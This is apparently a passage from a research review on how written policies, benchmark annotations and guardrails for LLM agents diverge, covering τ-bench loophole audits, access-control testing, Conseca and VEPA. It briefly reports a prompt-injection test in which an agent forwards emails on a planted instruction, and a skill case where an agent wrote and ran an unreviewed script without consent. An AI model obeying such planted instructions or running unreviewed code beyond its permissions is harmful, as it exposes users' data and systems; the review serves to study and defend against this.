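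### Outdated rules and rules that permit too much

A policy that was correct when written can also become wrong later. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution's agent that checked customers' identities. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants above a certain credit score. A person had to approve the new text before the agent could use it, and in the meantime the agent kept retrieving the old version and demanding the extra check. Internal auditors discovered the problem, which neither the agent nor its monitoring had detected.

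This specification failure happened outside a benchmark, and the compliance team had written the requirement down, so nobody has to infer it from an annotation. The agent correctly followed a rule that its owner had already withdrawn. A guardrail that read the same outdated copy would have allowed the action. The approval step, which was meant to prevent unauthorized policy changes, kept the outdated rule in place longer.

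Like the gaps in τ-bench, the outdated rule was too strict, so it inconvenienced customers but let nothing dangerous through. Policies that permit too much are a greater safety concern. *No Attack Required* (2026) found such policies in some agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. These skills had written safety rules for certain operations but none for equally sensitive ones in the same package. Agents followed the wording and carried out the unprotected operations without asking for confirmation.

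In another case, a skill for security audits included an instruction to run a script immediately, without asking for consent. The package didn't contain the script, so the agent wrote its own six-kilobyte version and ran it, although nobody had reviewed it. The instruction made sense only if the package contained the reviewed script.

Such flaws can be hard to see in the text. In these tests, agents violated the safety rules of 120 skills, including 46 for which Claude Opus 4.6 had rated every rule as well written. *No Attack Required* concludes that developers have to run the skills to find the defects. These results concern instructions to agents, not guardrails, but a guardrail that enforced the same rules would have no rule to apply to an operation that they don't mention. It is unknown whether PolicyBank could repair such a gap, because its published test cases contain none.

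### Whether the annotations express a requirement

The evidence from τ-bench depends on treating the annotated answers as the owner's wishes, but others have treated the same answers as mistakes. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the airline and retail tasks by hand and published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Where an answer conflicted with the policy, they generally kept the policy and changed the answer.

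Cuadron and colleagues illustrate incorrect answers with two examples, and both closely match gaps in *PolicyBank*. One is the exchange of an office chair for the same chair, which they replaced with an exchange for a different one. The other is a $150 certificate for a passenger who keeps a delayed booking, which they removed. They also removed the $50 certificate from task 2, from which Choi and colleagues derived one of their sets of compensation tasks. An agent that learned to pay compensation in such cases would therefore score higher on PolicyBank and lower on τ-Bench Verified.

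Other reviewers also treat the policy as correct when a task's answer conflicts with it. Princeton's *Benchmark*, which describes a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks, excludes tasks whose answers cancel flights against the policy or issue certificates when the required conditions are not met. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) counts an answer that conflicts with the written policy as a fault in the benchmark.

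Choi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that in ordinary benchmarking these answers are annotation errors and should be corrected to fit the policy. They reuse the errors deliberately because the conflict resembles the situation of a company whose documents lag behind what it wants. This is reasonable for their main purpose, which is to test whether an agent can learn an unwritten rule from feedback. Such a test needs a rule that differs from the text, whether or not a real airline would adopt it.

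The reply doesn't support broader claims. Choi and colleagues call policy gaps "pervasive", but a conflict that began as an annotator's mistake isn't evidence that companies write rules they don't mean. Their appendix goes further than the reply by describing the annotated answers as the original developers' intent. That is easier to believe for some rules than for others. A shop would plausibly replace a broken chair with an identical one, but an airline may have limited its insurance to health and weather on purpose, since covering every reason would cost more.

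The benchmark's later revision, τ³-bench, also gives little support to the idea that the answers reveal the developers' intent. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including two on compensation and the one on switching to JFK. For these three tasks, the maintainers changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions but left the airline's policy as it was.

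## When the policy permits several readings

A delayed passenger is given a certificate even though she keeps her booking. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of what the airline wants, while Cuadron and colleagues take it as a mistake. Both treat the $50 rule as having one meaning, which the certificate contradicts. Cao, a researcher at the travel technology company Amadeus, argues that a careful reader could defend either giving or withholding the certificate, and that the annotator simply chose one.

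Cao defines a policy loophole as a point where the policy is silent, ambiguous or contradictory, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. In an annotation conflict, no reading of the policy allows the expected answer. The benchmark's developers can fix a conflict by correcting the answer, but for a loophole they have to clarify the policy or accept several answers.

### Four tests for each clause

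Cao audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench in two stages. The first stage looks only at the text. With a language model's help in finding candidates, Cao went through each clause and applied four tests:

- Scope: does the clause cover the situation at all?
- Boundary: does it settle edge cases, such as a customer who declines an offer?
- Composition: if several clauses apply, is it clear how they combine?
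- Assumption: does the clause depend on something the policy never states?

The $50 rule fails the boundary test because it doesn't mention a delayed passenger who keeps her booking.

The second stage starts from failed runs. A task counts as affected by a loophole if the agent relied on a particular clause that is ambiguous or doesn't address the situation, and a competent human could defensibly have made the same decision. It doesn't count if the simulated customer departed from the script or the agent made a clear procedural error.

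The audit produced five kinds of loophole. The last column counts the entries of each kind in Cao's catalogue.

| Kind | What is missing | Example from the airline | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't address the situation. | May an agent cancel a booking and make a new one to get round a ban on changing it? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary case. | Does a delayed passenger who keeps her booking get a certificate? | 6 |
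| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines. | From what moment do the "last 24 hours" for a free cancellation run? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but the policy doesn't say whether an agent may apply them in sequence. | Can a customer upgrade a ticket and then change the flight? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance. | None that qualifies. | 0 |

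The only candidate for the last kind was the insurance rule, which is limited to health and weather. Cao excluded it because no reading of the policy allows the expected answer in task 44, but Choi and colleagues classify the rule as ambiguous.

Of the 17 loopholes, 15 are in the airline's policy and two are in the shop's. Cao found all of them in the first stage, and the second stage confirmed five. The total depends on how finely the auditor divides the text. For example, the catalogue lists the $50 rule twice, once for whether the customer must want a change for it to apply and once for what happens if they don't want one. Cao acknowledges that judging which readings are reasonable is subjective, so another auditor might get a different number.

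### An upgrade that may unlock a flight change

Under the airline's policy, customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but they can change the cabin of any reservation, including basic economy, "without changing the flights". In task 32, a customer has a basic economy booking for three people from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He is willing to upgrade to economy if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy.

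In the expected answer, the agent makes one call to change the cabin to economy, resubmitting the original flights, and a second to replace those flights with the nonstop one. Each call, taken alone, complies with a clause of the policy. But the policy doesn't specify whether a ticket that began as basic economy keeps its restriction after an upgrade. The words "without changing the flights" could forbid combining the two changes, or they could merely mean that a customer can change cabins and keep the same flights.

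Anyone who builds a guardrail for this airline has to choose. The ban could become either of these rules:

- deny a flight change ⇔ the booking's current cabin is basic economy
- deny a flight change ⇔ the booking's original cabin was basic economy

After the upgrade, a guardrail with the current-cabin rule allows the nonstop flight, and one with the original-cabin rule blocks it. Both rules are fair translations of the ban. A developer whose program looks up the cabin in the reservation implements the current-cabin rule, perhaps without noticing the choice.

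Even the current-cabin rule would block an agent that requested the new cabin and flight in a single call, because the booking is still basic economy when the guardrail checks it. Each of the three models that Cao tested did this once and scored zero, although the booking ended with the right cabin and flight. Cuadron and colleagues' corrected benchmark accepts either one call or two.

The models also disagreed about the rule itself. GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 described the upgrade as the way to make the flight changeable, while Kimi-K2-Thinking argued that the restriction still applies after the upgrade. In task 45, a customer with a basic economy ticket and a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance, and the expected answer is to refuse all three. In one run of that task, Kimi-K2-Thinking tried the upgrade approach it had argued against in task 32. A guardrail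 that has a language model interpret the policy at each check could be inconsistent in the same way.

### Lower scores on seven airline tasks

Cao ran each of the three models four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, for 1,968 runs in all. Loopholes affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. Average success was 37 per cent on the affected airline tasks and 51 per cent on the others.

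| Agent | Success on 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 5.0 |

The agents were also less consistent on the affected tasks. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four results, which is 0 if they all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others.

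Part of both differences comes from how Cao selected the tasks. The second stage confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run, so a task that every agent always passed could not be in the affected group. Any such tasks among the other 43 raise that group's average and lower its variance.

At least 12 of the 53 failed runs on the seven tasks had nothing to do with ambiguity. Seven of Kimi-K2-Thinking's eight runs on the two compensation tasks ended because of tool errors or missing data. Mistral-Large-3 twice accepted a customer's false claim to have gold status on task 5, and on task 45 it three times violated a restriction it had just stated correctly.

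Cao argues that if the affected tasks were merely harder, the strongest model's success rate should drop least on them, whereas GPT-5's dropped most. But the three models did about equally badly on these tasks, with 9, 12 and 10 successes in 28 runs each. GPT-5's drop is larger mainly because it did much better than the others on the remaining tasks. With only seven affected tasks, a single task can also change the result considerably. GPT-5 failed all four runs of task 29, which involves switching from LaGuardia to JFK, and in three of them it made a second booking without cancelling the first. If it had passed all four, its drop would have been about 18 percentage points instead of 32.

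In individual runs, agents quote the same clause and draw opposite conclusions, which is stronger evidence of ambiguity than the average scores. Removing the seven tasks raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0 to 64.5 per cent and its lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. This effect on the overall scores is modest for a company choosing between models.

### What the tools settle

The shop's policy is ambiguous in two places. The agent may call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order "once per order", but the policy doesn't say whether a failed attempt counts. It also doesn't say whether a customer can later cancel or return a modified order. Neither ambiguity affected a score. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status is no longer "pending", and the tools reject any further change.

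Cao proposes that a loophole affects scores only if the policy is ambiguous and the tools let an agent act on more than one reading. The retail tools contain 32 input checks, compared with 18 in the airline tools. Four order statuses block further action in retail, while only one status does so in the airline. The airline policy has 24 conditions and the retail policy has 13. According to the airline policy, the API does not check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to decide.

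The airline's policy is both more complex and less strictly enforced than the shop's, so comparing the two domains can't show which difference matters. Cao acknowledges this and suggests that complexity may explain the weaker enforcement, since complicated rules are harder to build into tools. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding checks to the airline's tools, or removing some from the shop's, without changing either policy.

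Chance may also explain the shop's clean record. Only five of the airline's 15 loopholes affected any task. If each of the shop's two had the same one-in-three chance, the probability that neither would affect a task is

(2/3)² ≈ 0.44

even if the tools made no difference. The shop has more tasks, which gave its loopholes more opportunities to appear. But Cao's catalogue marks both as untested, meaning that no current task raises the question.

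If the mechanism is right, enforcement makes an ambiguous policy behave like a clear one, because the program applies the same reading to every customer. The shop may not have wanted that reading. According to Cao's catalogue, the retail tool enforces a single attempt per order. But if only a successful modification changes an order's status, an agent could try again after a failed call, so the limit would be one success, not one attempt. Either way, a programmer settled a question that the policy had left open.

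A guardrail can resolve an ambiguity in the policy differently from the tools it is added to. For example, Sankar and colleagues say that their Lean rule limiting each retail order to one modification is stricter than the policy. An operator whose tools already resolve an ambiguity therefore has to make sure that the guardrail applies the same reading.

The retail tools also allow some actions that the shop's policy forbids, such as exchanging a broken chair for an identical one. Cao considered such exchanges and didn't count them as a loophole, so the absence of affected retail tasks doesn't mean the policy and the expected answers always agree.

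### Four verdicts on one certificate

The delay-compensation dispute concerns the same two tasks in every study. Choi and colleagues number them 2 and 27, as does Cao. Cuadron and colleagues give the same customers and amounts as Cao: Noah Muller receives $50 in the original answer, and Ethan Martin receives $150. Both customers complain about a delayed flight and keep their bookings.

| Source | What needs correcting | Treatment of the certificate |
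|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The policy, because it leaves out what the airline wants | Keep it as the airline's requirement |
| Cuadron and colleagues | The answer, because it breaks the policy | Remove it |
| Cao | The policy, because it allows both answers | Treat it as one of two defensible answers |
| The τ³-bench maintainers | The answer, which they label an "incorrect action" | Remove it |

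The wording of the rule favours withholding the certificate. Choi and colleagues quote a shortened version. In the full sentence, the agent can offer the certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". A change appears twice, as something the customer wants and as something the agent has done. To defend offering the certificate, a reader has to treat these words as describing the usual case, not as setting conditions. Cao considers this reading defensible. It is the weaker one, although the sentence does not explicitly exclude other passengers.

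Most of the agents that reached the decision took the stricter view. On task 2, GPT-5 withheld the certificate in all four runs. Mistral-Large-3 issued it in two of its four runs, but for the right amount in only one. In one run of task 27, GPT-5 decided it had to change the flights before sending a certificate, so it changed them and then sent the expected $150. The run failed because the expected database has the original flights. A guardrail that enforced the strict reading would have approved that certificate, so strict enforcement could reward an agent for changing flights only to make a certificate permissible.

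A third compensation task makes the original answers harder to explain. In task 5, a passenger with a delayed business-class flight doesn't clearly ask to change or cancel. She has no silver or gold status, but business class is enough to qualify under the written policy. The expected answer is to give her nothing. Under the strict reading, none of the three customers gets a certificate, and under the lenient reading, the agent may pay all three, but in the original answers only the first two are paid. Choi and colleagues' clarification fits all three answers if she had no insurance, because it leaves out business class. That lends some support to their view that the answers follow an unwritten rule, but an annotator who checked her membership and forgot about her cabin would have produced the same answer.

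### How the maintainers revised the tasks

The maintainers changed all seven affected tasks but neither policy file between the June 2025 and March 2026 versions that Cao compared. They removed the certificate from tasks 2 and 27. In task 2, they also told the simulated customer never to change or cancel, and in task 27, they added a check that the agent withholds the certificate because the customer doesn't want a change.

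The new answers adopt the strict reading. Cao says these revisions sidestep the ambiguity because both readings now lead to the same answer, but the readings still give different answers for a passenger who refuses any change. On task 5, the maintainers had the customer say that she doesn't want to cancel or modify her flight, so all three compensation tasks now follow the same rule, under which the silver member would get nothing.

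The two upgrade tasks fall under the same clause, but their revised versions have opposite answers. In task 32, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade the booking first and then change the flights, and the agent should do both. In task 45, the customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and the agent should refuse to change the flight. Cao regards these opposite answers as the strongest evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

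The two answers are less contradictory than they look. An agent shouldn't upgrade a customer who refuses an upgrade, whatever the policy allows afterwards. Cao's suggested repair, a single sentence telling agents not to propose the upgrade for this purpose unless the customer asks, would produce both answers. The answers conflicted more before the revision, when task 45 already expected the agent to refuse but the customer hadn't been told to rule out an upgrade. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each failed a run of that earlier version by taking the route that task 32 rewarded.

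The policy still doesn't specify what an agent should do for a customer who has neither requested nor refused an upgrade. A developer could infer from the benchmark's answer to task 32 that an upgraded ticket can be changed, but a company's guardrail developer has no such answers to consult.

Cao also cites later revisions to the tasks as support for the audit. The maintainers revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, and a random selection of 29 would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including all seven. But reviewers don't pick tasks at random, and many of these tasks had visible faults of other kinds. Princeton lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems with grading or specification. The overlap shows that the seven tasks had problems, but not that the policy was ambiguous. The maintainers placed only four of the seven in their category for policy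 loopholes, and the two tasks with certificates weren't among the four.

The verdicts on the certificate may not be independent, so counting them is a poor way to choose between readings. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, writes that many of its revisions came from outside audits, especially a corrected version of τ²-Bench from Amazon. Cuadron and colleagues also work at Amazon, so Sierra may have adopted their verdict rather than reached it independently.

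### Whether there is one requirement

If a text is ambiguous, several functions could serve as the written policy π_spec in the definition of a policy gap. Let R be the set of functions that a competent reader could defend. The text leaves a call a open in state σ if

∃ψ, ψ′ ∈ R : ψ(σ, a) ≠ ψ′(σ, a)

A guardrail enforces one of the readings that the policy permits. When those readings disagree about whether to allow a call, comparing the guardrail with the policy can't show that its choice is wrong, because a different choice would be just as faithful to the text. Someone has to ask the policy's owner which choice is right.

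The policy's owner may not have decided yet which reading is right. The annotator of task 2 paid a delayed passenger who kept his booking, and the benchmark's maintainers later decided against paying him. The annotator may have made a mistake, the requirement may have changed, or nobody may have decided the question until the maintainers had to. The tasks don't show which explanation is right, and each implies something different about what the airline required in 2024.

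Whether a case is a "specification failure" therefore depends on whose decision defines the requirement. An agent that follows the written rule and refuses to compensate the silver member commits this failure if the original annotations express the requirement, but makes no mistake if the τ³-bench answers do. Researchers have also proposed opposite versions of the missing rule. Choi and colleagues' clarification makes compensation independent of any change to the booking, while Cao's proposed sentence denies it to anyone who declines to change or cancel. Either would make the policy clearer, but a guardrail built from the first would allow a $150 payment to the silver member that a guardrail built from the second would block.

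A developer who preferred the τ³-bench answers could use PolicyBank in the same way to teach an agent the opposite rule. This weakens the idea that feedback brings an agent closer to a requirement that already existed.

The full sentence also makes the certificate optional, since the agent "can" offer it "as a gesture". Even for a passenger who meets every condition, paying and not paying may both comply. A guardrail can handle this by permitting a payment without requiring one, but a benchmark that compares the final database with one expected version has to count one of the two outcomes as a failure.

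## Finding and repairing gaps in a policy

Suppose the airline decides that a delayed passenger with silver or gold status or insurance should get a certificate whether or not she rebooks, and that nothing else about the rule should change. Someone still has to check whether the formal rules give that result, and whether correcting them would change anything else. Security researchers worked on both problems long before language-model agents existed, because companies face them with access-control policies, the rules on who may read or change which data.

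### Tests that lead to an undecided case

A developer can test a policy by giving it sample requests and comparing its decisions with the expected ones. *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, by Martin, Xie and Yu, says such testing is often ad hoc and proposes measuring how much of a policy the tests cover. If no test triggers a rule, the tests will miss any mistake in it.

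Tests can trigger every rule and still miss mistakes. To estimate how many they miss, a developer can use mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the policy and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If a mutant doesn't change any test's result, the tests would probably also miss a real mistake of that kind.

The strict reading of the compensation rule permits a certificate if the flight was delayed, the passenger is eligible and she wants to change or cancel. A developer writes two tests, both with an eligible passenger who wants to change. Her flight was late in one test and on time in the other. Removing one condition at a time gives three mutants of the rule.

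| Condition removed | Late flight | Flight on time | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original rule) | Permit | Deny | |
| The flight was delayed | Permit | Permit | Yes |
| The passenger is eligible | Permit | Deny | No |
| She wants to change or cancel | Permit | Deny | No |

To detect the last mutant, the developer needs a test with an eligible passenger whose flight was late and who keeps her booking. The silver member fits this description, so the developer has to write down the expected answer for her. If the developer takes that answer from the policy document, the test will confirm the $50 rule. Asking the airline will reveal the mistake. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) lists this need for a source of right answers as a drawback of testing. Cao's four tests for each clause lead to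 the same question about the expected answer, using only the policy text.

In a test similar to mutation testing, Ravindran and Deochake removed some of ToolGuardian's rules, including those on combinations of tools. Its decisions became much worse, so their scenarios exercise those rules. But Martin and Xie (2007) write in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* that tests written by hand often leave much of a policy's behaviour untried. Xu writes in *Benchmarking Testing Methods for Access Control Policies* that methods for testing policies in XACML, a standard access-control language, have a poor record of detecting faults.

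### What a change to a rule permits and forbids

Fisler and colleagues describe a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the change did. Their program, Margrave, answers that question for policies written in a subset of XACML. It works out the decision for every possible combination of attributes under the old and new policies, and lists the combinations for which the two differ:

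Change(π_old, π_new) = {(σ, a) : π_old(σ, a) ≠ π_new(σ, a)}

The change from one policy to another has the same form as the policy gap. A program can compute the change because both policies are written in a formal language, whereas it can't compute the policy gap because nobody has written the requirement as a function.

In the main example from Fisler and colleagues, a university lets faculty assign grades and then adds teaching assistants, who should handle internal grades but not final ones. A careless administrator gives the assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not, and four of them involve final grades. An attentive administrator would notice the mistake without having stated any formal property in advance. Margrave can also expose it by checking a stated property, such as that no student may assign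 final grades, but they point out that organizations rarely manage to list every property they care about.

The same analysis works on the compensation rule. Choi and colleagues' clarification drops the condition about changing or cancelling but also omits business class. For a passenger whose flight was late, the two versions are:

- old: (status ∨ insurance ∨ business class) ∧ wants to change or cancel
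- new: status ∨ insurance

Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations, and the decision changes in seven of them. In six, a passenger with status or insurance keeps her booking and now gets a certificate, as the airline wants. In the seventh, a business-class passenger with neither status nor insurance wants to change her flight, and the new rule denies her the certificate the old one allowed. An owner who had only the silver member in mind would see this unintended denial in the list before anyone deployed the new rule.

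Margrave is fast enough for routine use. Fisler and colleagues tried it on a policy with 50 attribute values, taken from a working system for managing academic conferences. Converting the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. A request on which two versions disagree can also serve as a test case for telling them apart. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the manual for a later version of the tool, gives an example in which two conference policies disagree on whether an author who is also a reviewer may read a paper assigned to her despite a conflict of interest.

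The analysis can't decide which differences are intended, and it covers only conditions the tool can represent. Fisler and colleagues left complex conditions to simulation and testing. If a guardrail's rules depend on the meaning of a conversation, a program or a person would first need to reduce that conversation to attributes.

### When no rule covers the call

Testing will not find every uncovered case, so the owner has to choose what happens to the rest. The guardrail can deny the call, permit it or ask a person. Let p be the chance that the owner would forbid an uncovered call, B the cost of a false block, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of asking someone. The expected costs are:

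- deny: (1 − p) · B
- permit: p · M
- ask: A, if the person always decides correctly

Suppose that wrongly withholding a certificate costs the airline $200 in lost business, wrongly paying one costs $150 and asking a staff member to decide costs $5. If the airline would refuse 30 per cent of the requests its policy doesn't cover, denying them all costs an average of $140 per request, permitting them all costs $45 and asking staff costs $5. Permitting them all is the cheapest choice only if the airline would refuse fewer than about 3 per cent. If a call could erase a customer database, wrongly permitting it would cost so much that permitting is rarely worth it. An owner can therefore set different defaults for different tools.

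Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, show that an overly strict policy can stop an agent from doing its work. They gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email. It completed none of them under a policy that barred every change to data, because every task required a change. Under a policy that permitted everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but it also followed a malicious instruction in an email.

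Asking works only if the person pays attention. In the example above, a staff member who approves every request without reading it brings the cost to $50, more than the cost of permitting everything. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier studies in which frequent requests for confirmation tired users and led them to grant too many permissions. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect their method to require fewer requests but did not test this.

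### A policy written for one task

Conseca writes a new policy for each task. A language model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and the context that the developer trusts, such as folder names and known email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions. The model lists the calls that the task may need, with conditions on their arguments and a reason for each. Ordinary code then enforces this list and denies any call that the list doesn't cover.

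For example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. Under the policy, the agent may send email from her account to a work address if the subject line contains "urgent", but it may not delete any email.

With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without any policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca permitted forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These early tests used one planted instruction, tasks the researchers wrote themselves, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced.

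The code guarantees only that the agent stays within the policy, so the policy itself has to be checked separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian explicitly list the policy generator among the parts they trust, and they write that a policy can be only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that assuming a safe generator undermines the design's guarantees, though it describes the assumption as implicit. A developer can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, and an expert can check later that each condition matches its stated reason.

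Their own example shows why the expert is needed. The stated reason is that the recipient must be one of the user's work contacts, but the condition as printed accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including one at "work.com.example.org", which an outsider could register.

Reviewers may find a missing rule harder to notice than a wrong one. In *The AI Agent Code of Conduct*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract security requirements from the design documents of two company applications. Security engineers could reject the resulting guardrails or request changes, but they deployed the guardrails for both applications after minimal changes. Yet the best model had found only 53 per cent of the requirements in the engineers' own reference policy for one application and 19 per cent for the other. Newer models may well find more.

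User approval suits a personal assistant better than the airline's agent, whose user is the customer and not the policy's owner.

### Rules that change with feedback

Some gaps will appear only after deployment. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that revises its own formal rules when it makes mistakes.

A language model first turns each proposed action into a typed event, a record with eight groups of fields (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool) whose values come from fixed lists. The model enters "unknown" where the evidence doesn't settle a value. Each rule has conditions on these fields and a decision, allow or refuse. For example, one rule refuses actions that send confidential data to a recipient outside the company. If no rule applies, VEPA abstains and leaves the decision to a fallback that the operator chooses.

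After each batch of events, VEPA receives labels showing whether some of them should have been allowed or refused. It separates the cases that its rules got wrong or left undecided from those they got right. A language model then proposes a patch that adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges rules. A program rejects the patch if a rule uses an invalid field or value, or if two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same event. For any two rules r and r′ with decisions d and d′, it requires

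d ≠ d′ ⇒ Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) = ∅

where a rule's scope is the set of all events that meet its conditions. The model receives an example of any conflict and can try again, for up to 30 proposals per update.

VEPA doesn't forbid a patch from overturning earlier correct decisions. It gives each remaining candidate π a score F(π) between 0 and 1 on the failures and a score K(π) on the cases that were right before, and selects

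π_new = argmax min(F(π), K(π))

Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 on the failures and 0.8 on the earlier cases, and another scores 0.7 and 1.0. VEPA compares the lower score of each candidate, 0.8 and 0.7, and selects the first, although the second would preserve every earlier correct decision.

Finally, VEPA activates a rule only when enough labels support it. It estimates the rule's error rate from the labelled events in the rule's scope, and the median estimate must be at most 5 per cent. This takes 13 supporting labels if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. Later contradicting labels can deactivate the rule. Because the test uses the median, the estimated chance that an active rule's true error rate exceeds 5 per cent can be as high as one half. Nguyen and colleagues chose this lenient setting so that the policy would grow quickly. They warn that the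 estimated error rate may be too low because some of the same labels helped to create the rule.

### An update that fixes one case and breaks another

Suppose that the airline uses VEPA and a label shows that the silver member should have been paid. The model proposes a patch based on the clarification, with three rules for passengers whose flights were late:

- If the passenger has silver or gold status, allow the certificate.
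- If the booking includes insurance, allow it.
- If the passenger has neither, refuse it.

The last rule can never apply to the same passenger as the other two, so the patch has no conflicts. It fixes the reported case, but it also denies payment to a business-class passenger who has neither status nor insurance and wants to change her flight. She would have received it under the old rules.

VEPA detects this error only if its labelled cases include such a passenger, and even then her case only lowers a candidate's score. The requirement for supporting labels may not prevent the error either, because most passengers with neither status nor insurance fly economy and are rightly refused. If 51 labels support the refusal rule and two contradict it, VEPA activates the rule, even if those two labels belong to the only business-class passengers it covers.

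The new permission can pass in the same way. Twelve labelled certificates for silver or gold members who did change their flights, plus the silver member's own case, are enough to activate it. Only the silver member's case concerns the disputed situation. A change analysis would show the owner both effects before the update. An operator could add this step because VEPA's rules are formal.

VEPA can make such distinctions only if its fields record the relevant facts. If no field shows whether a passenger wants to change her booking, no patch can restore the old treatment of business class. Nguyen and colleagues leave changing the fields to future work.

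### Tests with correct and corrupted labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent runs from three safety benchmarks, 3,293 examples in total. The benchmarks cover dangers such as planted instructions, data leaks and misleading tools. VEPA started without any rules and made its decisions on each batch before receiving labels for a random half of it. They compared it with methods including AGrail, which keeps a changing list of safety checks, and LiSA, which stores safety rules in ordinary language and reuses only those with enough support.

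The scores below are F1 scores from the final round on a mixture of the three benchmarks, and they run from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (for "refuse", the share of the guardrail's refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of cases it should have refused that it did refuse). Each score is the average of the F1 for "allow" and the F1 for "refuse". The last column gives the share of initially correct decisions that later updates made wrong.

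| Guardrail | Score | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |

The scores count only events that VEPA's active rules covered. In separate tests, these rules covered 80 to 89 per cent of each benchmark by the final round. When Nguyen and colleagues counted every abstention as an error, removing the check for invalid and conflicting rules lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, and removing the requirement for supporting labels lowered it by 0.03.

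These results show that VEPA can learn rules from labels. It started without a policy document, so nobody has tested whether it can repair a flawed one. The runs were also recorded, so no agent could react to a blocked action, and Ray's argument about such tests applies.

A guardrail that learns from labels depends on correct labels instead of a correct written policy. A policy can be free of conflicts and still be wrong, as when its only rule is to refuse everything. If one reviewer labels the silver member's certificate "allow" and another labels it "refuse", VEPA can build a consistent policy from either reviewer's labels. PolicyBank's rules likewise depend on the developer's feedback.

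Mistakes are easier to find and correct one at a time with VEPA, because an owner can read each rule alongside the cases that support or contradict it, and a single corrected label counts against a bad rule. But customers rarely report wrongful payments, so staff would also have to label a random sample. VEPA still scored 0.79 when it received labels for only 5 per cent of events, so the sample might not have to be large.

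Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. They first flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, as LiSA's developers had done. VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. They conclude that VEPA is more robust to such errors. But if this test used the same mixture of benchmarks, VEPA's score fell the most, by 0.05, compared with 0.04 for LiSA and 0.01 for AGrail.

In a second test, the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the labels, choosing only examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. VEPA scored 0.83, and the best of the other methods scored 0.81. The score covers all kinds of events, so it doesn't show how many planted instructions got through.

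Neither test covers reviewers who all apply the same mistaken rule. Their errors would reinforce one another, unlike random errors, which tend to conflict with the correct labels around them. If the airline's staff label events by the old document, 13 refusals of delayed passengers who kept their bookings are enough for VEPA to activate a rule that denies the silver member her certificate.
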